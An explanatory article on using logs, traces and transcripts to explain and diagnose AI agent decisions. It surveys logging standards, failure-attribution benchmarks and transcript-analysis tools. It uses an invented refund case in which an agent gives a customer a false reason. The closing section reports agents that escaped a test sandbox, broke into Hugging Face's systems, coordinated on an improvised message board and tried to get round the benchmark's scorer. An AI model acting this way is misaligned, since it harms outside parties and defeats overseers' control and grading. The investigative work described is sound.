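# Using records of system behaviour to explain and diagnose AI decisions

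## Why a record made for testers can also explain a decision

AI systems that act on someone's behalf, by searching files, calling other software or sending messages, usually leave a record of what they did. Engineers arrange this mainly for testing. When such a system gives a wrong answer or does something harmful, a person has to review the run to work out how it happened, because the final output rarely contains enough information. If a tester can reconstruct a decision from the record, a program might be able to do the same and explain the decision to whoever it affects. That program could even be the system that made the decision.

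The proposal predates today's language models. Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) made it in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, for robots and other autonomous systems that plan toward explicit goals. They wrote that such a system should record the decisions it makes while planning and acting, summarise its activity in terms people understand, and answer questions about particular choices. Their example is a military robot that carries out a mission and then answers a supervisor's questions in a debriefing. A list of actions would not be enough for that, so they wanted the system to remember the alternatives it considered and its reasons for picking one, much like the think-aloud protocols that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon collected from people solving problems. *Explainable Agency in Artificial Intelligence Research and Practice*, a book on the same programme,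 distinguishes explainable agency from interpretable machine learning, which typically gives an expert some insight into a learned model. Explainable agency is for a wider audience, including the people who use the system.

Work on records of current AI systems' behaviour has mostly served developers. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) observed that existing methods for analysing these records aim at debugging, monitoring and failure analysis, and set out to reuse the same records for end users.

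### Records, logs and traces

An *agent* is a system that chooses actions over several steps. A language-model agent does this by calling a language model, which generates text, and *tools*, which are other software such as a database search or a payment service. Engineers record what the agent does using *instrumentation*, which is code added to the agent or placed at its boundary.

*Record* is the general term for anything stored about a run that lets someone reconstruct it later. The simplest kind is a *log*, a sequence of event entries, each usually with a time and a source. A *trace* links the entries of one run to show which steps led to or contained others. It is made up of *spans*. Each span is one timed operation, such as a model call or a tool call, with a pointer to the operation that started it. OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, a documentation page for a widely used monitoring standard,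 describes a trace as roughly a collection of structured logs with context and hierarchy added. The *transcript* is the part of a trace that a person can read. It contains messages, tool calls, tool results, and the *written reasoning* that the model produces before it acts or answers.

Practitioners do not agree on what these terms mean. hamel.dev's *What is a trace?* (2025) notes that monitoring vendors define traces and spans differently, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses transcript, trace and trajectory as synonyms for the complete record of one test attempt. It is still useful to reserve "transcript" for the readable conversation, because a record of that conversation may not reliably link the operations behind it.

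*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, describes agents' logs as semi-structured. The instrumentation fixes the fields and the parent-child links, while the fields mostly contain free text that depends on the task. A program can follow the links mechanically, but it has to interpret the text and can get it wrong.

A transcript also differs from the outcome, the state of the world after the run. In an example from Anthropic, an agent may finish by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Testers need both. When a run fails a test, the transcript lets them see whether the agent made a mistake or the grading code rejected a valid answer. Grading faults can have a large effect on scores. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing research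 results, partly because the grading code penalised "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". A researcher found this and several other problems, and the score rose to 95% after the fixes and a move to a less restrictive setup.

### An invented refund

In this invented case, a shop uses a language-model agent to handle refund requests. The shop's current policy allows refunds up to 30 days after delivery.

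1. A customer asks for a refund.
2. The agent looks up the order and finds that it arrived 40 days ago.
3. It searches for the refund policy and opens the first page it finds, an outdated one that allows 60 days.
4. It writes "within the window".
5. It issues the refund.
6. It tells the customer that it approved the refund because the item was faulty. Nothing in the record supports this: the customer reported no fault and the agent never checked for one.

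The error starts at step 3, and the harm happens at step 5, when the money leaves the shop. The reason the customer hears at step 6 has no connection with either. Step 4 adds no mistake of its own, although it contains a false statement about the shop's policy. Forty days is within sixty, so the statement follows from the page the agent had just opened.

### What happened, why, and where it went wrong

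Someone looking into this run could ask three questions. The simplest is what happened, which the numbered list answers. The second is why the agent issued the refund. This calls for an *explanation*, an answer to why a system did one thing, often why it did that rather than something else. Judging by the record, the agent issued the refund instead of refusing it because the page it had opened allowed 60 days and the order was 40 days old. The third question is which step made the run fail. This calls for a *diagnosis*, and the answer is step 3.

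*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) represents a failed run as a sequence of outputs h₁, …, hₙ, one per step. The diagnostic task is to find e, the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure, and a method succeeds if the step it predicts equals e. The paper also reports a looser score, which only requires the predicted step to belong to the right agent. This score is uninformative for a system with a single agent, like the shop's, because it is always perfect. A closely related notion, the *decisive error step*, is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success, which one could in principle test. Step 3 fits this definition if the agent should have checked the date on the page. Whoever left an old policy where a search would find it might be equally to blame, but that person's actions lie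 outside the run.

An action can need explaining even when no step failed. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who asks about a late parcel and immediately receives a refund. No tool reports an error and the customer may well be pleased, so a method that searches for failures finds nothing. The system issued the refund because of a stored memory of earlier refunds that had earned high scores.

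The invented run also shows why a stated reason needs checking. People call an explanation *faithful* when it matches what happened or, by a stricter standard, what produced the decision. "The order was within 60 days" meets the first standard, but "The item was faulty" does not. It is harder to establish whether the words at step 4 steered the model toward step 5, because a language model can write down reasons that play no part in its choice. The message at step 6 is a *self-report*, the system's own account of its behaviour, and it was sent even though the same record contained the material for a better account.

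A program could use these six entries alone to explain the refund and to detect that none of them mentions a fault. Vineis and colleagues build on this kind of comparison. They break the user's goal into separate requirements and check, step by step, whether the agent acts as if a requirement is settled before the trace contains evidence for it. They state that their method does not judge whether the agent's final answer is correct.

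The 30-day limit appears nowhere in the run. A tester at the shop knows it, or looks it up, and only then sees that step 3 went wrong. A program can do the same reconstruction only if it also gets the outside information the tester used. For example, a sample refund test from Anthropic includes a check that tests whether the agent's response is based on the policy text it fetched. Applied to the invented run, that check would flag the faulty item but pass "within the window", since the fetched page did allow 60 days. Longer logs do not automatically help, and Wang and colleagues likewise conclude from their survey that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence.

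### Why scoring input features says little about a long run

Explainable AI already had many tools before language-model agents arrived. Many of them are *feature attribution* methods, which score each input feature by how far it pushed a particular prediction up or down. LIME fits a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour around a single input. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, treating features as players. It compares the output with and without each feature across combinations of the others, then averages the differences. For a model that grants or denies loans from a fixed list of facts about the applicant, the scores show how much each fact counted for or against approval.

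In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents from static predictors. A static predictor is a mapping y = f(x), and an explanation concerns one input and one output. An agent produces a trajectory (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …), where s is its internal state, a the action it takes and o what it observes in return. Success or failure belongs to the trajectory as a whole. If a tester computed attribution scores for step 5 of the refund run, the phrase "within the window" would probably score highest. That result would be accurate but not much use, because it would not show where the phrase came from.

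Calculating Shapley values with the parts of the system as the players doesn't help much either. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, argue that Shapley values need every combination of players to have a meaningful result, and that in a chain of dependent parts most combinations are undefined or fail trivially. Suppose the refund goes out only if the order lookup, the policy search, the language model and the payment tool all work. Any combination that lacks one of them yields no refund, so a part contributes something only when it is added last. Each part is equally likely to be last, so each receives a quarter of the credit. The payment tool, which only carried out an instruction, therefore scores the same as the search that supplied the wrong page.

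Failures that develop over several steps are even harder to explain. Zhu and colleagues describe a misperception at step t that narrows the agent's reasoning at t+2, affects its choice of tool at t+4 and surfaces as a failure at t+7. A correct explanation of each step can still miss why the run failed. The partial explanations also come in units that cannot be added together, such as highlighted pixels for an image model, weights on words for a language model and a list of calls for the tools. Current explanation tools also reveal little about which stored memories an agent retrieved or ignored, or how outdated ones shaped what it did next, which is close to what went wrong in the shop. *Accountability Layers* (Gilpin, 2023) had similarly criticised explaining one subsystem at a time, with self-driving cars as the main application, and proposed building a system-wide account from the subsystems'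 own explanations. Zhu and colleagues grant that the older methods work well on individual components. They base their argument on the structure of these systems and do not test it with an experiment.

Chaduvula and colleagues ran experiments on both static classifiers and agents. They trained two classifiers to pick out IT jobs among job advertisements, then checked whether the feature rankings held steady when they perturbed the data. The rankings correlated at 0.86 for a logistic regression over word frequencies and 0.61 for a small neural network, where 1 means an identical order. For agents, they used 50 airline customer-service tasks and 33 web-assistance tasks. GPT-5, a language model, read each trace without knowing how the run had ended and flagged violations in six categories, including poor tool choice and an inconsistent view of the task's state.

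Inconsistent state tracking stood out in the airline runs. The judge flagged it in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones, a ratio of 2.7. Runs with the flag succeeded 37.5% of the time, and runs without it 73.5%. Those percentages fit 16 flagged runs and 34 others, so changing a few verdicts would shift them considerably. They also imply 31 successes, whereas the paper's summary of the same benchmark lists 28. Only two of the web tasks succeeded, too few for a comparison. Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that the results are mostly correlational and that using a language model as the judge introduces some subjectivity.

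They then tried to combine the two approaches. They reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no entries, one per category, fitted a logistic regression that predicts success from those entries, and computed SHAP values for it. Alignment with the user's intent was the most influential (0.47), followed by state tracking and correct use of tools (both about 0.42). This is a reasonable summary of what tends to go wrong across many runs. As the researchers stress, the scores could not show where a particular run failed, but this was almost inevitable because the six entries contained no step numbers. The researchers also did not check the judge's flags against known error locations. The experiment therefore does not measure how often reading traces finds the right location, and the case that it locates failures better rests on how the two methods work.

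Attribution may still be useful if it scores parts of the run's own history. Qian and colleagues reveal that history to the model one component at a time (a user message, a tool result, a retrieved memory) and measure how much each addition raises the log-probability of the action the agent eventually took. They then score individual sentences in the components with the largest gains, by deleting each sentence to see how far the probability drops and by keeping only that sentence to see how much support remains. They tried this on eight constructed runs with one model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In about 94% of cases, the top-ranked sentence was one that all five human annotators had marked. That is encouraging for so small a test, though it measures agreement with people's guesses about what influenced the model. In the refund run, such a method could plausibly pick out the policy page at step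 3, but it would do so just as readily if the policy were current, because the score measures the page's influence and not its accuracy.

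## What gets recorded, and whether it is enough

Qian and colleagues could score the sentences of a tool result only because their record included its text. Many records of the refund run would not include the text of the policy page. Whoever instruments an agent decides what to keep, often with storage costs and customers' privacy in mind, and any later explanation can draw only on what was kept.

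### Where, what and how

Wang and colleagues compare logging methods by where they observe a run, what they store and how they obtain it.

A method can observe the run as a whole, linking events and keeping them in order. It can record the inputs and outputs of individual model or tool calls. It can also record messages between agents, or between an agent and an outside service. If the shop added a second agent to approve refunds, a tester with complete logs of both agents' calls would still have to guess which request led to which approval, unless the logs linked the two.

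Wang and colleagues sort the stored information into five kinds:

- *Execution context*: which agents took part, how they relate to each other and what state they were in.
- *Inputs and results*: prompts and responses, tool arguments and the data that tools return. The text of the outdated policy page belongs here.
- *Runtime metadata*: times, costs and counts of *tokens*, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes.
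- *Reasoning*: plans or rationales, where the system exposes them.
- *Permissions*: what the agent had authority to do. In the shop, this might include the largest refund it could issue without asking a person.

Engineers can put the capturing code inside the agent's own framework. AgentTrace, a logging framework by AlSayyad and colleagues (not the other system of the same name), wraps the agent's functions in code that records the arguments, runs the function and records the value it returns. Engineers can instead intercept activity at a boundary the agent has to cross, such as a gateway in front of its tools, the network connection or the operating system. AgentSight does this with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the operating system. From outside the application, it captures both the traffic to the language model and the effects on the computer.

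Wrapper logs can identify the agent and step behind each call, but they miss whatever happens outside the wrapped functions, such as a file being deleted by a script that the agent started. Monitoring at the operating system level records the deletion but not the decision that caused it, which somebody then has to work out.

Most of the methods that Wang and colleagues compared record activity from inside the system, and only a few combine inside and outside views. The resulting logs commonly include inputs, outputs and timings, but fewer include reasoning or permissions. Wang and colleagues attribute this to access. Code can copy operational data as they pass through interfaces, but a developer has to deliberately expose a rationale or permission and attach it to the action. The comparison covers 16 of the survey's 90 studies. It describes what researchers have built, and commercial deployments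 may differ.

### One span from the refund run

The table shows a span for the model call in which the shop's agent wrote "within the window" and requested the refund. The field names follow OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, and the values are invented. The span's name combines the operation and the model, following the pattern in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*.

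| Field | Value | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| name | `chat example-model` | operation and model |
| trace ID | `7f3a…` | the same for every span of the run |
| span ID | `c41e…` | this call |
| parent span ID | `a09b…` | the operation that started this call |
| start, end | 10:42:07.1, 10:42:08.9 | timing |
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | `chat` | kind of operation |
| `gen_ai.provider.name` | `example-provider` | who supplies the model |
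| `gen_ai.agent.name` | `refund-agent` | which agent |
| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | `conv_118` | which conversation |
| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | 2140 | size of the input |
| `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | 46 | size of the output |
| `gen_ai.input.messages` | optional | customer's request, order details, text of the policy page |
| `gen_ai.output.messages` | optional | "within the window" and the request to call the refund tool |

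The parent pointer leads to a span called `invoke_agent`, which covers the agent's whole turn. The order lookup, the policy search and the refund each have a span with the same parent. A tester can tell from the pointers and times that the search came before this call and belonged to the same turn. The tester needs the input messages to learn whether the 60-day text reached the model.

OpenTelemetry leaves the message fields empty unless somebody switches them on. An older edition, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, explains that this is partly because users may type sensitive information and monitoring systems can only handle so much text. Defaults vary between products. Among the agent frameworks supported by Cloudflare, a company that hosts software for other businesses, Think stores no messages or tool results by default, while Flue stores both. Cloudflare may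 also truncate long messages and tool results, and its documentation warns that traces are "not a complete or lossless record of a conversation".

The field names are still changing too. OpenTelemetry labels these conventions as under development and now keeps them in a separate repository (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every release from v1.37 to v1.41, starting with v1.37, which replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. OpenTelemetry asks that existing instrumentation keep emitting the older names until a developer opts into the new ones, so a program that reads traces from several systems has to recognise both.

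A *provenance graph* stores the connection that parent pointers leave out. Its nodes are pieces of data and the operations that used or produced them. In the refund run, it would link the outdated page to the search that returned it and to the model call that read it, and link that call to the refund. A tester could then trace the refund back to the page. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe one such design, PROV-AGENT, as an extension of a general provenance standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, with added entities for AI agents in scientific workflows. If the shop keeps old versions of its pages, the graph could store an identifier for the exact version instead of the full text, which might ease the privacy problem.

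### A reason written at the time

Vispute and Kadam, who work on Oracle's cloud infrastructure, want records to include the agent's reasons as well. Their *Agent Execution Record* requires the agent to fill in three fields at every step: its *intent* (why it chose this action), its *observation* (what it concluded from the result) and its *inference* (how that changes its strategy). The record also holds each version of the agent's plan, and each revision points to the step that prompted it. A final verdict lists the steps used as evidence and the alternatives the agent rejected. A separate opening entry stores the versions of the agent and prompt, the chain of authority behind the run and identifiers for the documents in the model's input.

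Their worked example is an agent that investigates why clients cannot connect to a database:

1. The agent looks up the database's network name, gets three addresses back and rules out a naming fault.
2. It checks the processes that accept connections and finds none running on the third machine. It infers that this explains the symptom but not the underlying cause, and it revises the plan to investigate that machine.
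3. It examines the machine's status and then its system logs, and concludes that the machine ran out of memory.

For the refund run, such a record might give the intent "check whether the order is inside the refund window", the observation "the policy allows 60 days" and the inference "a 40-day-old order qualifies". A tester could compare these entries across thousands of refunds without interpreting free text each time.

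The alternative is to work out the reason afterwards. Watson, a system that Wang and colleagues cover in their survey, reconstructs candidate reasoning from an agent's observable inputs and outputs. Vispute and Kadam argue that this cannot work reliably in general, because different reasons can lead to identical actions. The database agent might check for connection processes in one run because it is working through every layer of the system in order, and in another because it recognised a code in the error message. The tool calls would be the same, so if the model did not state its reason, a reader could not tell from them which one applied. If it did state its reason, the wording would vary from run to run. They claim only that extraction gives no stable and comparable result, not that it is impossible.

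This is a good argument for asking early. The outcome also cannot shape a reason recorded before the action, whereas it could have shaped the shop agent's story about a faulty item, which came after the money had gone. However, the example entries in the Agent Execution Record don't give a separate time for the intent, and each entry also contains the tool's result, so a tester cannot confirm from the entry alone that the intent came first.

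Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that the agent supplies all three fields itself. It may make up a coherent story, or fill the fields with plausible phrases that mean little. Testing whether the written reasoning reflects what produced a decision requires experiments on the models themselves. Requiring the fields may also change the behaviour they document, since Vispute and Kadam observe that asking for structured reasons often improves an agent's responses.

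Their worked example shows how a weak reason can enter the record. The verdict rules out a network fault because all the machines were reachable, and it cites step 1 as evidence. But step 1 only looked up the machines' addresses, which doesn't involve contacting them. The first plan included a separate network check, but the revised plan dropped it. A careful reader can find this gap more easily than in free text because the record stores the pointer to step 1, the tool's output and both plans.

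Vispute and Kadam propose checking the agent's account by intercepting its tool calls, shell commands and file changes and storing them where the agent cannot alter them. A program then compares this record with the agent's account, checking for omitted actions, invented actions and mismatched inputs, and computes a fidelity score between 0 and 1. In one kind of error from their deployment, an agent reported searching the Montreal region when its tool call had specified Ashburn. The comparison would not catch the network claim, because the lookup happened as reported.

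Reasons recorded while an agent is deciding therefore seem to be better evidence of what it reported at the time than reasons inferred later, and they are easier to test against its actions. Nobody has yet shown that they come closer to the true cause of the decision. Vispute and Kadam describe a planned evaluation, including expert ratings of 50 sampled intents, but report no results from it.

### What the model received

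Other researchers have measured how much a diagnosis suffers when parts of the record are missing. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, built a benchmark called TraceElephant from 220 failed runs of three agent systems. Captain-Agent assembles a team of agents for each task, Magentic-One has a fixed team under a coordinator, and SWE-Agent is a single agent that edits software. The researchers routed every request to the language model through a proxy, which captured complete inputs without changes to the agents' code. At each step t they stored

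oₜ = (xₜ, yₜ, a(t), step ID, agent ID),

where xₜ is everything the acting component received, yₜ is what it produced and a(t) is the component. They also stored the system's configuration and design, including its prompts and tools.

Three people with experience of debugging such systems marked the component and step responsible for each failure. They first worked separately, and their agreement was 0.72 on components and 0.64 on steps, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They then resolved their disagreements together. An automated judge based on GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, tried to identify the same components and steps with different parts of the record hidden.

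With the full record, the judge found the right component in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. Step accuracy fell to 23% without the configuration and design, to 19% without the inputs and to 17% without either. The drop when the configuration was hidden fits the argument in *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) that an agent's failure can begin before the run, in its prompts.

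The abstract of *Seeing the Whole Elephant* reports that full traces improve accuracy by up to 76%, which Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, cite as 76.5%. This is a relative gain. Step accuracy rises from 17% to 30%, which is 13 percentage points, and 13/17 is 0.765. Component accuracy rises from 54% to 66%, a relative gain of 22%. Chen and colleagues also call these two relative gains an "accuracy drop" at one point, but measured from the full record, step accuracy drops by 43%. Even with the full record, the judge picked the wrong step in about 70% of the runs.

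Chen and colleagues conclude that the important information missing from output-only records is the input to each model call, and that intermediate reasoning text does not make up for it. The output-only records could include reasoning and tool results, and the judge still did poorly. In the refund run, such a record might contain the page that the search returned, but it would not show whether the model received the whole page, a shortened version or a summary that left out the date. The experiment is good evidence that inputs matter, but weaker evidence about the value of reasoning text, because the researchers never removed that text while keeping the inputs.

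### Telling the origin from the symptom

One drawback of using naturally occurring failures for this kind of test is that people have to judge where each one began. Zhu and Pu avoided this problem by injecting the faults themselves. Their benchmark simulates workflows that must update one particular record, such as an order. At a chosen step, a component passes on a reference that is valid but belongs to a different order, so nothing looks wrong yet. Several steps later, another component uses the reference to look up the order, a tool successfully updates the wrong one, and a final check reports the mismatch. The wrong update is a symptom of a failure that began at the step that chose the reference. The refund run followed a similar pattern.

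The benchmark has 96 traces without faults and 216 with faults, which form 108 pairs. The two traces in a pair have the same task, symptom and outcome, but the wrong reference enters at a different component in each. Five language models had to classify several versions of each trace as faulty or fault-free and identify where any fault began.

With the full trace, all five models detected faults almost perfectly, but their accuracy at naming the exact origin ranged from 33.8% for Qwen 3.7 Max to 97.2% for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. When the trace included only fields that map directly onto OpenTelemetry's conventions, the models still scored at least 99.5% for detection on F1, a measure that penalises both missed faults and false alarms. But their accuracy at naming the origin never exceeded 0.5%, and 99.0% of their answers on faulty traces named the later symptom.

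This result doesn't show how well OpenTelemetry works in general, because Zhu and Pu chose a small set of generic fields and left out message content, which the conventions allow systems to record. Their setup is closer to a deployment with message recording turned off. The near-perfect detection was also due in large part to the final check inside each workflow. The shop has no such check, so every span in the refund run could be marked successful.

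Zhu and Pu then divided the full trace into seven groups of fields and hid them selectively. The table gives the range of the five models' accuracy at naming the exact origin, on a subset with 144 faults.

| Information left in the trace | Exact origin found |
| --- | --- |
| All seven groups | 40.3–100.0% |
| All except the decision (the reference a component chose) | 0% |
| All except provenance (what each reference stands for, and retrieved documents) | 9.0–66.0% |
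| All except links between steps | 56.2–100.0% |
| All except tool inputs and state changes | 81.2–100.0% |
| All except evidence from the final check | 39.6–99.3% |
| All except error status | 41.0–100.0% |
| Only identity, decision, provenance and final check | 86.1–100.0% |
| Only decision, provenance and final check | 5.6–61.8% |
| Only tools and state, final check and error status | 0% |

The zero score with decisions hidden is partly due to the design. Hiding the decisions makes the two traces in a pair identical, so no method could tell them apart. A method that gave both the same answer could still have been right about one of them, but the models fell to zero because 98.1% of their answers named the later step at which the reference turned into an actual order. The result for removing provenance is more informative, since the decisions stayed in place and scores still fell by between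 19.4 and 79.9 percentage points.

More data sometimes made diagnosis less accurate. Four of the five models did at least as well without the tool inputs and state changes as with the full trace. Qwen 3.7 Max found 40.3% of origins with the full trace and at least 86.1% with only four groups of fields. Zhu and Pu suggest that additional detail about later events can draw a model toward those events. For reliable diagnosis, a developer might therefore do better to record who made each decision and which source they relied on than to record every state change.

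All of these traces come from one artificial kind of fault. In a small pilot with another kind, where a component accepts evidence it should have questioned, GPT-5.6 Sol found 92% of 25 origins with the full trace and none with the decisions hidden. Zhu and Pu also tested the five models on 218 of the TraceElephant runs, whose failures arose naturally. The models found the decisive step in 9.6–24.3% of runs with the content present and in none with it removed. Those scores are lower than the 30% Chen and colleagues obtained with an older model, but the tests are not equivalent. Zhu and Pu cut the middle out of any recorded request longer than 3,000 characters, which removed some of the inputs that had mattered in the earlier experiment.

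### Recognising that the evidence is missing

If a model cannot tell from a record where a fault began, it should answer that the evidence is insufficient. Zhu and Pu tested this with pairs of traces whose faults had different origins but whose text became identical once certain fields were hidden. Any model that named a single origin was guessing, even if it was right.

When hiding fields left the trace visibly sparse, no model named a single origin. When the trace was equally ambiguous but still detailed, Claude Opus 5 named an unsupported origin in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4% and GPT-5.5 in 87.5%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max did so every time, although the instructions were to abstain if the evidence did not identify one origin.

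A stricter prompt, which asked the models to eliminate competing origins before answering, reduced the rate to zero for Claude Opus 5, 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 38.9% for GPT-5.5. It made no difference for the other two models. It also made GPT-5.6 Sol decline to answer more often when the evidence was adequate, in 34.0% of those cases, up from 24.3%. Prompting alone is therefore an uncertain safeguard. For the shop, ordinary code could first check whether the span for the model call contains its untruncated input messages. If it does not, the code could withhold the question of why the agent issued the refund.

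## How testers and investigators reconstruct a decision

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an equivalent of the aircraft flight recorder for robots. Their *ethical black box* would continuously record what a robot senses and the relevant parts of its internal state, so that an investigator could establish how and why the robot caused an accident.

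Suppose a delivery robot hits a pedestrian, and its motor commands show that it never braked. An investigator with only the motor commands could not tell whether the robot failed to detect her or detected her and kept going. Sensor data would show whether she was in view, and the internal state would show whether the robot had classified her as an obstacle.

Winfield later chaired the group that drafted IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems from the engineering association IEEE. It defines separate scales for users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each scale starts at 0, which means no transparency, and goes up to 5. For users, the levels concern what they can find out:

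1. Documentation explains how the system generally behaves.
2. Interactive training material lets users rehearse situations.
3. Users can ask the system why it did what it just did.
4. Users can ask what it would do in a situation they describe.
5. The system explains itself continuously and adapts to what the user needs to know.

The levels for investigators concern stored data, and higher levels require fuller recording. The standard does not set the level a particular product should reach. Developers can use the scales to write a specification, and assessors can use them to check a finished system.

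Investigators still need a good record for users to get a good answer. If the customer in the refund run had asked for a reason, the agent's story about a faulty item would have looked like a level 3 explanation, and someone would have had to check the record to find that nothing supported it.

### Transcripts too long to read

A tester can read the refund run in a minute, but some tests of language-model agents now produce hundreds of pages. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems testers face with such long runs. A final score does not show the strategies an agent abandoned or the mistakes it recovered from. Reviewers have no extra time to read the longer transcripts, and long runs cost so much that testers can afford only a few repetitions. Testers also find it hard to tell whether a result comes from the model or from the tools and instructions around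 it.

Testers use language models to do much of the work of reading transcripts. Typically, a tester writes a *rubric*, a set of defined categories, and a model uses it to label parts of the transcript. Inspect AI records evaluation runs, and Inspect Scout searches and labels the recorded transcripts, with or without a language model. Docent, made by the research organisation Transluce, lets a person explore transcripts interactively with a model's help.

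Transect, which the UK AI Security Institute released in October 2026, builds on Inspect Scout. It is designed for applying the same analysis to many runs, whereas Docent is more for open-ended exploration. An analysis has four main steps:

1. The analyst writes a configuration for a family of similar tests. It describes the task and defines the categories of activity to look for. The analyst separately chooses which models will do the labelling and how often each will repeat it.
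2. Transect places the run on a shared timeline with one turn for each output of the main agent. The timeline shows the order of events, though not how long they took.
3. Programs called *scanners* go through the transcript. Structural scanners extract recorded facts, such as token counts or messages from a human operator, without using a language model. Judged scanners ask a language model to label what the agent was doing.
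4. Transect puts the results into tables and a report. Each label links back to the turns it came from, so a reviewer can check it against the transcript.

The links in step 4 are especially important because, without them, a reviewer who doubted a label would have to search the transcript for the passage behind it.

### What Transect found in one research run

Pilditch and colleagues demonstrated Transect on an agent doing machine-learning research. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7, received a brief based on an unpublished paper by human researchers and had to produce a finished manuscript. A human operator could help with practical problems but did not direct the research. The run generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them from *sub-agents*, to which the main agent delegated work.

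According to the report, the agent spent a long opening stretch mostly sorting out permissions and tools, with frequent help from the operator. It then alternated between building benchmarks, evaluating models and trying to falsify its results, and spent the final part writing and reviewing the manuscript. Writing and reviewing accounted for about three quarters of the tokens in the breakdown by activity, while thinking up solutions took only about 22,000.

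Of the main agent's 580 outputs, the judge labelled 56 as reflecting, 27 as interpreting evidence and only two as forming a hypothesis. The agent may have rarely formed hypotheses. The scanner may also have missed some that appeared in passing while the agent was doing something else, because it gave each output a single main label. Or the agent may have reasoned in ways the transcript did not record. Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat a missing label as weak evidence that a behaviour was absent.

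Some findings depend less on a model's judgement. A search of three registries of academic publications confirmed 20 of the 46 references in the agent's manuscript and matched the titles of another eight. The other 18 were unconfirmed, compared with 4 of 69 in the human paper. A reference missing from the registries may still be real, but the search gives a reviewer a short list to check by hand.

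Investigators can also infer more from records than the records establish. Of the operator's 57 messages, 18 came within three steps of the start of a new phase of work. The operator might have caused those changes, or might have written because the agent was already changing course. Similarly, a scanner found 922 cases in which one part of the system read a file that another had written. The records show that the reading part opened the file, but not that it used the contents.

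### How much depends on the analyst's choices

Pilditch and colleagues warn that analysts have a great deal of freedom when they read transcripts with a model's help. They choose which model to use as the judge, which rubric to apply, whether to label single tool calls or longer stretches, and which statistics to compute from the labels. Even when each choice is defensible, an analyst who chose differently might reach a different conclusion. The judge also produces more text for people to check, and that text can sound more confident than it should.

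Fixing the categories in advance and saving the prompts, judges and responses makes these choices visible. Transect can also repeat the labelling to check whether the results are stable. In the research run, the judge gave 474 of the 580 outputs (82%) the same research label all five times. However, the judge was Claude Opus 4.7, the same model that had produced the transcript, and five matching answers from one model may repeat the same misunderstanding. To find out whether the labels are right, someone would have to compare them with labels that human experts assigned independently.

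### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well they can exploit software flaws. Some of its agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators who reconstructed the attack worked from very different records.

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its own logs and concluded that an autonomous agent system was responsible for the intrusion, but did not know which model powered the system. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the intrusion, and had come across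 an OpenAI server name in its own investigation. These details allowed the companies to link their records, which neither could have done alone.

OpenAI had records of what its agents had written as well as what they had done. It gave many of these to two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws mainly on two sources:

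- a copy of a message board that the agents had improvised to communicate with one another, containing more than 70,000 messages and files;
- about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited written reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long.

The investigators traced messages to the agents that had written and read them. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and roughly 700 had joined the attack. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not query the model behind most of the activity, and they had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask the company for data.

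The transcripts included approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. To build a timeline, the investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the actual time, such as in a web server's reply, and estimated the times of the actions in between. They then checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

Nobody could read all the transcripts in six days, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's models. It searched every transcript twelve times, each time for one kind of behaviour, such as helping other agents or trying to deceive people. It listed relevant passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent reviewed the highest-rated passages and a random sample of the others, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators checked as much of this as they could by hand.

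### Why the agents attacked

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the benchmark. OpenAI's technical report in August also describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. But METR concluded that most of the agents focused more on the workings of the benchmark's *scorer*, the program that graded them.

The agents' earlier messages help explain why. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the required answers anyway, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained improperly. Information about the scorer might have solved that problem, but an answer key would not have.

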